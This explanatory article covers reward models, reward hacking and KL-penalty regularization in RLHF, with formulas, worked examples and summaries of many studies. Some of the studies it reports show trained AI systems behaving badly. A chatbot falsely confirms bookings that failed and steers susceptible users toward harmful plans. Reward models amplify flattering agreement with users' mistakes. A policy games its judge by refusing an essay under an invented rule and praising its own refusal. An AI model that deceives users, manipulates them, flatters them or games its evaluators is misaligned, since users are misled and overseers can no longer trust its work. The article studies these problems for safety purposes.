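# Penalizing departure from a human model's training distribution

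## What is a human model, and why does it fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A human model is a learned model that predicts how people would judge an output or an outcome. Developers use human models to train AI systems on tasks whose quality no formula can measure, such as answering questions helpfully. The most common kind is the reward model, which scores outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

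A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared, but the last step of training tends to push the system toward different answers. One family of defences penalizes the system for leaving the human model's training distribution. How much such a penalty can help depends on where the human model makes errors.

The running example is an assistant that answers questions from the public. Paid raters compared pairs of its early answers, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons now scores every answer the assistant gives in training. The assistant is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question.

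### Why a model takes the place of live judges

The obvious reason to use a human model is that reinforcement learning needs a score for a huge number of attempts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that people cannot practically give feedback on every one. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), agents trained for 50 million steps of play with at most 6,800 human comparisons.

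Live judges are also open to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users rated the chatbot down when it mentioned the failure, and during training it began to report bookings that had never gone through. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to identify them from cues in their background and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. The users were language models, some of them prompted to react like gullible people, so the experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to manipulate susceptible judges but doesn't measure how many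 real people are susceptible.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that when an agent's actions can alter the feedback that determines its reward, the agent can raise its reward by altering that feedback. One remedy it describes is to use the reward function that people's feedback would have produced if a fixed, unoptimized policy had been acting. Developers can approximate this by fitting a reward model once, to answers from before reinforcement learning began, and then freezing it, so that flattery and pressure during training cannot change how the model scores answers.

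A frozen human model also keeps its mistakes, and an optimizer can search for them for as long as training lasts. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. In three of nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning, with the predicted score rising while the real game score collapsed. Lasting exploitation appeared only with frozen feedback, because continued labelling let annotators mark down an exploit once it became common. However, most of those labels came from a program that read the true game score, which an agent can't deceive. Continued labelling by humans can also repair loopholes, but it creates a risk that the agent will learn to manipulate the raters.

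### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model are usually comparisons: a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

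Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. By the formula, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same figure, since only the difference counts. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picked B, it is 1.31, and the next adjustment reduces A's score relative to B's. In Lambert's account of common practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the question and answer into one number.

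The reward model's training loss averages only over the pairs of answers that raters saw. The model will still score an answer unlike any of these, but that score depends on whichever pattern it happened to learn from the data.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs on which developers trained the human model. Here, each input is a question with its answer. The distribution's support is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those in the training distribution, so the human model has to extrapolate. With text, familiarity is mostly a matter of degree, because a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea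 of support to individual tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that reward models were much less accurate on responses containing an unsupported token.

The proxy reward is the human model's score. The true reward is the value people would assign after full and careful consideration. Human labels are costly, so experimenters often use a gold model, a stronger model whose scores they treat as the true reward.

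Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower, but precise definitions differ. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) counts a single training update as reward hacking if it raises expected proxy reward and lowers expected true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the end result with a reference policy, a fixed policy that is usually the model before reinforcement learning. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and defines hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below what the reference policy achieved. The correlation condition excludes cases such as training on the true reward with its sign flipped, which would also make things worse but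 which nobody would call hacking a proxy.

Overoptimization is the gradual form of reward hacking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the proxy and the true reward usually rise together for a while before the true reward declines. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a case in which the proxy was a score against a rubric, a list of grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than it had been at step 240. Opryshko and colleagues' definition counts an update after the peak as hacking if it lowered the true reward, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires the true reward to have fallen below its starting level.

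### Why a good test result says little

Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some comparisons from training and counting how often it predicts the rater's choice. The held-back comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons, so the check only covers familiar inputs.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how misleading this can be. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

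| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding task has the clearest explanation. Most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, where the distance from spoon to mouth rises and falls with the signed difference between their positions, which turns negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. The reward model learned to use the signed difference. It correctly ranked spilling below feeding, but it ranked moving the spoon behind the patient's head above both. Rater error didn't cause this, because the preference labels came from a known reward function. The optimizer didn't fail either, since the learned reward gave the bad feeding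 policy 277 points and the good one 124.

Length can play the same role for the assistant. Suppose raters compared answers of fifty to four hundred words, and the longer answer was generally better. A reward model can fit those data well with the rule that longer is better, and then give its highest score to a rambling four-thousand-word answer that no rater would read to the end. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of length to illustrate "extremal Goodhart," in which optimizing a measure pushes a system to extremes where the measure no longer correlates with the goal.

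Optimization also makes rare errors common. Suppose a reward model misjudges one in a thousand of the assistant's answers and scores those above all the others. The model will pass almost any accuracy test. But a procedure that draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will return a misjudged answer about 63% of the time.

Work on language models supports this. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and equally accurate reward models could produce quite different policies. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from Qwen's own training runs, stating that a higher benchmark score for the reward model does not necessarily go with a better final model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces one of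 these benchmarks, calls accuracy necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives part of the reason. During training the reward model scores only the current policy's own answers, so its accuracy on other answers may not matter. The policy's answers also change as training proceeds, so a test made at the start gradually becomes less relevant.

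### Errors inside the familiar region

A human model can also be wrong about kinds of answer that appeared thousands of times in its training data, because the raters' choices differed from what careful judgment would favor. In the booking chatbot example, a rater who cannot see the failed tool call will tend to prefer the false confirmation, and a reward model trained on such choices will score false confirmations highly.

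The best-studied case is a bias toward agreeable answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several new responses per question and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses increased agreement with the user's mistake on the questions where agreement scored better and reduced it on the rest.

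No distance penalty can remove an error of this sort. A response that warmly confirms a user's mistake is ordinary text. The reference policy may write such responses often and the comparison data may be full of them, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag them. A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference policy's probabilities. Shapira and colleagues also proved that even weak optimization under this penalty increases the share of agreeing responses if they score higher on average under the reference policy. A heavier penalty makes the increase smaller, but eliminates it only by blocking all learning from the reward. Fixing the error requires better labels or a correction aimed at agreement itself, which needs a reliable detector of agreement.

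These tastes can affect finished products. Lambert describes the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the assistant affirmed a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". He notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to supportiveness.

### Three places to put a penalty

To address errors on unfamiliar inputs, designers can apply a penalty to the policy's choice probabilities, the states it reaches, or the input the human model receives.

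A penalty on choice probabilities compares how likely an answer is under the trained policy and under the reference policy, and lowers the reward as the two diverge. The KL penalty works this way, and most RLHF implementations used it as of 2026, according to Lambert. It takes little compute because both models output these probabilities anyway.

A penalty on states matters once the assistant acts over many steps. If it manages a user's files, for example, a command that deletes a folder may differ from a harmless one by a few characters, and a small increase in the probability of that command can lead to situations that no rater has judged. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions each policy visits over time.

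The remaining option is to test the input itself. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar an answer is to the human model. Designers can then lower the reward for unfamiliar answers or, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggested, pass them to a person.

These penalties can disagree about the same answer. Suppose the reference policy writes fluent Portuguese but the raters compared answers only in English. The KL penalty doesn't discourage answers in Portuguese, yet the reward model was trained on no comparisons in that language. Or suppose the raters also compared answers from a second, better assistant. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves toward those answers, although the reward model has plenty of data on them. Dai and colleagues object that the KL penalty doesn't account for where the reward model is reliable, and so can keep a policy near its starting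 point when it could reach better answers.

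## How does a KL penalty keep a policy close to a reference?

A KL penalty lowers the reward when the policy makes an answer more probable than it was under the reference policy. The reduction is small if an answer's probability doubles but large if a one-in-a-million answer becomes routine, so training will favour such a rare answer only if the human model scores it far above the alternatives.

KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to what the first one does. For a question *x*, a trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, it is

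$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on every answer and positive otherwise. People often call it a distance, although swapping the two policies usually changes the result. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

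where *r* is the proxy reward and β is the price of one nat. With β at 0.1, a policy that moves 10 nats from the reference has to gain more than one point of average proxy reward to come out ahead.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took this objective from a branch of control theory and applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to imitate existing melodies, then improved it with a reward for following rules of music theory and a penalty for departing from the imitation model. They used the penalty partly because hand-written rewards often cannot be fully trusted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a language model with a reward learned from human choices, partly to keep the policy within the range where that reward is valid. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020),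 in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave a similar reason when they trained a model to summarize Reddit posts.

### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula, which Lambert derives in a few lines. KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's own answers, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

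$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a policy if its values summed to one. Call their actual sum *Z(x)* and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence from π to π\*, minus log *Z(x)*. Training cannot change *Z(x)*, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two policies match. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one.

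*Z(x)* cancels when two answers are compared, so each extra β points of score multiply an answer's odds against the other by *e*, or about 2.7. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is meaningless without the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's answers. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its score.

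### Three answers and one mistake

Suppose a user asks the assistant a question and only three answers are possible. One is vague, one is clear, and one is full of invented citations. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 5, but the 5 is a mistake: on careful judgment, people would value the invented citations no more than the vague answer. The formula gives these best policies:

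| β | Vague | Clear | Invented citations | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 64.7% | 32.8% | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 23.5% | 26.5% | 49.9% | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 98.7% | 4.48 |

At β = 1, the answer with invented citations has half the probability, and the clear answer is less likely than it was before training. At β = 5, the answer with invented citations stays near 2.5%, but the clear answer gains less than four percentage points. The clear answer peaks at 37% when β is about 1.75, where the answer with invented citations has 13%. As β decreases, the clear answer's probability rises and then falls, which is a small example of overoptimization.

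If the reward model had correctly scored the invented citations at 0, the policy would have given the clear answer 53% of the time at β = 1. The penalty slows learning from both correct and mistaken scores. It helps in this example only because the reference policy rarely invented citations. If the reference policy had given invented citations 29% of the time and the clear answer 1%, the same penalty would have held back the clear answer.

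*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 70 to 1 for the vague answer over the invented citations. At β = 1, a score of 5 counts as evidence of 148 to 1 for the citations, whether or not the score is accurate, so the posterior odds are about 2 to 1 in their favour.

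The Bayesian view also gives the penalty a purpose beyond preventing reward hacking. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward, and that it destroys the variety of a language model's output. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing β.

### Applying it token by token

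No one can sum over every possible answer, so implementations estimate the penalty from answers the policy actually writes. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, which makes the log-ratio a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

The policy writes an answer, and both the policy and the reference model compute the probability of each token in it. The training program subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's, multiplies the difference by β and deducts the result from the reward. In Stiennon and colleagues' setup, the reward model scores only complete summaries, but the difference in log-probabilities is available at every token.

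If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the log-ratio is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, the log-ratio is −0.69, and the policy receives a small bonus. The penalty on a single answer can therefore be negative, even though the true average is never below zero. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), many training frameworks instead use an estimate that has the same average but is never negative.

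The penalty sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, so it doesn't distinguish many small departures from one large one. A total of 5 nats can come from 400 tokens that each became about 1% more probable, or from one token that became 148 times more probable. The second case is more worrying, because Dai and colleagues found that reward models are much less accurate on responses containing an unsupported token.

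### A fixed price or a fixed budget

Developers can fix β and accept whatever divergence results, or fix a target divergence and adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues did both. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, but runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For continuing a story in a given style, they set target divergences of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for vividly descriptive text. A controller changed β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below.

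For a given reward model, the two approaches lead to the same family of best policies, since each budget corresponds to some β. They differ when the reward model's mistake is larger than expected. If the invented citations had scored 10 instead of 5, their share would have risen from 50% to 99% with β fixed at 1. With a strict budget of 1.67 nats, their share could not exceed about 51%, whatever the score. The drawback of a target is that the controller keeps lowering β until the policy has moved the full distance, even if the only remaining gains come from mistaken scores.

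Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm for RLHF, has a separate limit. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain that PPO restricts how far each update moves the policy from its current version. This keeps training stable, but many small updates can still add up to a large departure from the starting point. The KL penalty penalizes that total departure. He, Qu and colleagues argue that imposing both limits can keep the policy from exploring good answers that the reference policy rarely writes.

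### Why the direction matters

The KL penalty averages over the trained policy's answers, so an answer the policy has stopped giving adds nothing to it. Suppose the reference policy admits ignorance in 1% of its answers, and the trained policy never does but otherwise keeps the same proportions. The divergence is only 0.01 nats. If the trained policy instead always gave an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time, the divergence would be 4.6 nats. The penalty therefore does little to protect a rare good habit that the reward model undervalues.

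Swapping the policies gives a penalty averaged over the reference policy's answers, which becomes infinite if the trained policy drops any of them completely. The usual names are "reverse KL" for the standard penalty and "forward KL" for the swapped one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets the two objectives side by side and shows that their best policies differ. Under forward KL, as *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives, the best policy is

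$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example with β = 5, this gives the clear answer 31.0% and the invented citations 7.4%. The standard penalty does better on both counts, with 32.8% and 2.5%. At β = 1 the invented citations reach 79% under forward KL, against 50% under the standard penalty. Forward KL preserves a trace of every old answer, but in this example it does less to stop a rare mistake from taking over.

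*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared forward and reverse KL on mathematical reasoning with a small Qwen model and found that reverse KL worked better. According to the paper, forward KL probably kept the outputs more varied than mathematics needs. The comparison measured mathematical performance, so it doesn't show which direction better prevents reward hacking.

### Best-of-*n* sampling on the same scale

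KL divergence can also measure methods that leave the policy's parameters unchanged. In best-of-*n* sampling, the reference policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues give the divergence of the result as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula above follows from ranking all the reference policy's possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank *u* by *n·uⁿ⁻¹*, and the formula is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers. It gives 1.84 nats for *n* = 16 and only 5.91 for *n* = 1,000.

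The formula assumes that no answer is sampled twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that in general it is an upper bound on the true divergence. With two equally likely answers, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula is accurate when every individual answer is very improbable and *n* is not too large, as is often true of long text.

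In the three-answer example, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.29 nats, below the bound of 1.84. It returns the clear answer 85% of the time and the invented citations 15% of the time. The best KL-penalized policy at the same divergence returns the clear answer only 30% of the time and the invented citations 41%. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so mistakenly scoring the invented citations 5 has the same effect as scoring them 1.1. The penalized policy earns the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence, 2.4 points against 1.6, and here it does so by returning the overscored citations more often. With 69 samples, however, best-of-*n* also returns them half the time.

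The same number of nats can therefore mean different things for different methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although the reinforcement-learning policy had moved further from the reference. The direction of the KL also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound for forward KL as *n* − 1 − log *n*, or 12.2 nats at *n* = 16. This is much larger than the bound for reverse KL because best-of-16 almost never returns the reference policy's lower-scoring answers.

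### The reference policy is not the training data

Using the penalty to keep answers within the human model's training distribution assumes that answers typical of the reference policy are also common in that distribution. The earlier example of answers in Portuguese broke this assumption.

Ziegler and colleagues came close to meeting this assumption in their simpler runs, where raters compared only answers sampled from the reference policy. The match was imperfect because raters saw only four answers per question, so an answer with a 1% reference probability would be missing from about 96% of those sets. The policy could still give that answer 1% of the time without penalty.

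The gap is wider in Stiennon and colleagues' work. Their raters compared summaries from the current policy, the initial supervised model, several baselines and the people who wrote the original posts. The penalty measured distance only from the initial supervised model, so it could discourage a style that was common in the human-written summaries, even though the comparisons covered it well.

The KL penalty also doesn't account for unfamiliar questions. If the raters saw only cooking questions, the assistant can answer a medical question as the reference policy would and incur no penalty, even though the reward model is extrapolating.

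Developers can narrow the gap by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which Ziegler and colleagues found important for summaries but not for their style tasks. The training data then change with the policy, while the original reference stays fixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore proposes a method that repeatedly corrects and retrains the reward model for the policy's current answers, and measures KL from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In its experiments, tuning β improved the gold score of ordinary PPO, but not to the level of the combined method.

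## How much has the KL penalty helped in experiments?

In most experiments on language models, the KL penalty has kept the policy closer to the reference policy but has not made it better than an unpenalized policy at the same distance. Training with the penalty has clearly beaten training without it in some cases, mainly where the reference policy was already good at something the proxy reward left out.

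### The gold-model experiments of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the baseline for later work. Instead of paying for human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-*n* sampling, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

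The gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the researchers fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

Here *R* is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and α and γ are constants fitted separately for each method. (The paper calls the second constant β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) At small distances the α term dominates and gold reward rises. The γ term grows faster, so it eventually cancels the gain. With α = 1 and γ = 0.25, for instance, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at a KL of 4 nats and returns to zero at 16, after which the policy is worse than the initial one. The best-of-*n* curve always returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak. For reinforcement learning the factor is *e*², about 7.4, so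 the decline is slower.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. They attribute the γ term mostly to the proxy's errors on out-of-distribution answers, which is consistent with γ shrinking as the proxies grew larger. The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

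All these runs left out the KL penalty. In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied its weight and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, but an unpenalized policy had the same gold reward when it passed that distance, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. The penalized runs earned more proxy reward at a given KL distance, but their gold reward was not measurably higher.

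The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the policy's drift from its starting point. This seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit KL penalty did, and the researchers did not know why.

Even if the penalty only imitates early stopping, it can help a developer who knows roughly where gold reward peaks. But finding the peak requires human labels or a gold model, and a developer with either can keep the best checkpoint instead.

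### A newer judge and a range of weights

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that graded answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these graded answers. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and others gave the score immediately.

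The researchers then trained three language models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the judge gave its score immediately, most policies eventually earned its maximum score of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

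Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty with the largest of these judges and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This judge's agreement with the gold judge on held-out answers was 87.8 out of a perfect 100. They compared penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at every weight.

In the same study, policies trained against the reasoning judges earned high gold scores by using a trick. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on habits, and the policy refuses, invents a rule that forbids essays, and adds a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response a 9. One such policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark with a different judge. These results show that a policy can hack the gold model too, so a rising gold score is weaker evidence than a falling one. The runs had no KL penalty, so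 they don't show whether one would have prevented the trick.

### Shortcuts the reference already takes

The weights in the sweep may have been too small, so it helps to compare them with those in *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which went up to 1.0. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on a separate set of competition problems peaked and then fell. The training problems had checkable answers, so a mistaken reward model did not cause the decline. They returned to the best checkpoint, made it the reference policy, and resumed training with different penalties.

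KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. For comparison, DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001 to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the KL, since the standard penalty does little to preserve answers that the policy stops giving. Suppose the reference solves a kind of problem by a shortcut in 20% of attempts and by a more general method in the rest. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a reverse KL from the reference of only log 5, or 1.6 nats. If the shortcut works on the training problems but fails on new ones, the reward for using it can outweigh the penalty, and the policy can lose the general method. Their measurements fit this account, since heavier penalties sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL, which is sensitive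 to dropped answers, fell much more slowly.

Their remedy supports the same diagnosis. To each group of sampled answers they added one correct answer from the reference policy, so that policy's methods kept earning reward. This alone stabilized training, and together with a change to the update rule it raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8%. But the remedy needs a reliable way to check that the added answer is correct. A human model might select an answer only because it rates that answer too highly.

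### A bound on the size of the change

A penalty on distance also contains no information about which answers are good. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make this point precise in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for training with an automatic verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer. They assume the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's answer, and *K* the KL divergence from the reference. Training with a penalty weight β maximizes *p* − β*K*. If training follows the exact gradient, this quantity never falls. A policy that starts at the reference has *K* = 0, so at any later time

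$$K \le \frac{p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{start}}}{\beta} \le \frac{1 - p_{\text{start}}}{\beta}$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. Applied to accepted errors, it gives

$$|p_{\text{error}} - p_{\text{error, ref}}| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts half of the reference's answers. With β = 10, *K* cannot exceed 0.05 nats, and the share of accepted errors can change by at most 16 percentage points. If that share was 20% at the start, it could end anywhere between 4% and 36%. With β = 0.1, the limit on *K* is 5 nats, and the second inequality no longer limits how much the share can change.

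The bound does not determine whether errors will rise or fall, and Moya and colleagues proved that no penalty of this kind can guarantee that they fall. Suppose the verifier accepts exactly the same answers in two cases, but the correct answers it accepts in the first are errors in the second, and vice versa. The verifier's verdicts and the KL penalty are identical in both cases, so training makes the same updates. Any update that makes accepted errors rarer in the first case therefore makes correct answers rarer in the second. A penalty can still reduce errors on a particular task, but a guarantee requires further information about correctness.

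The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so correct answers and accepted errors keep the proportions they had in the reference. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that this helps only if those proportions are better than the ones training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, ordinary training was already suppressing the errors, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

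An experiment by Moya and colleagues illustrates the opposite situation. A small language model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it was enough to pass. The model first learned from demonstrations, half with correct answers and half with wrong answers that the verifier accepted. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

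The experiment did not vary a KL penalty, but the formula suggests that if the starting model produced correct answers and accepted errors equally often, the best policy under an ideal penalty would too. About half of its accepted answers would then be right, which is far better than 2.2% but far below the 95.2% that the researchers reached by checking a quarter of the accepted answers for actual correctness and using the results to correct training.

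Results with learned reward models also suggest that it helps to constrain the policy selectively. In a summarization experiment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that heavier KL penalties kept the policy closer to the reference but restricted exploration. A method that instead suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference policy worked better than lowering β during training, which in turn worked better than keeping β fixed.

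### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best KL-penalized policy and solves it for the reward, which comes out as β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers, which leaves this loss:

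$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, *y_w* is the answer the rater preferred, and *y_l* is the other answer. The penalty weight β remains, but the policy has no separate proxy to exploit.

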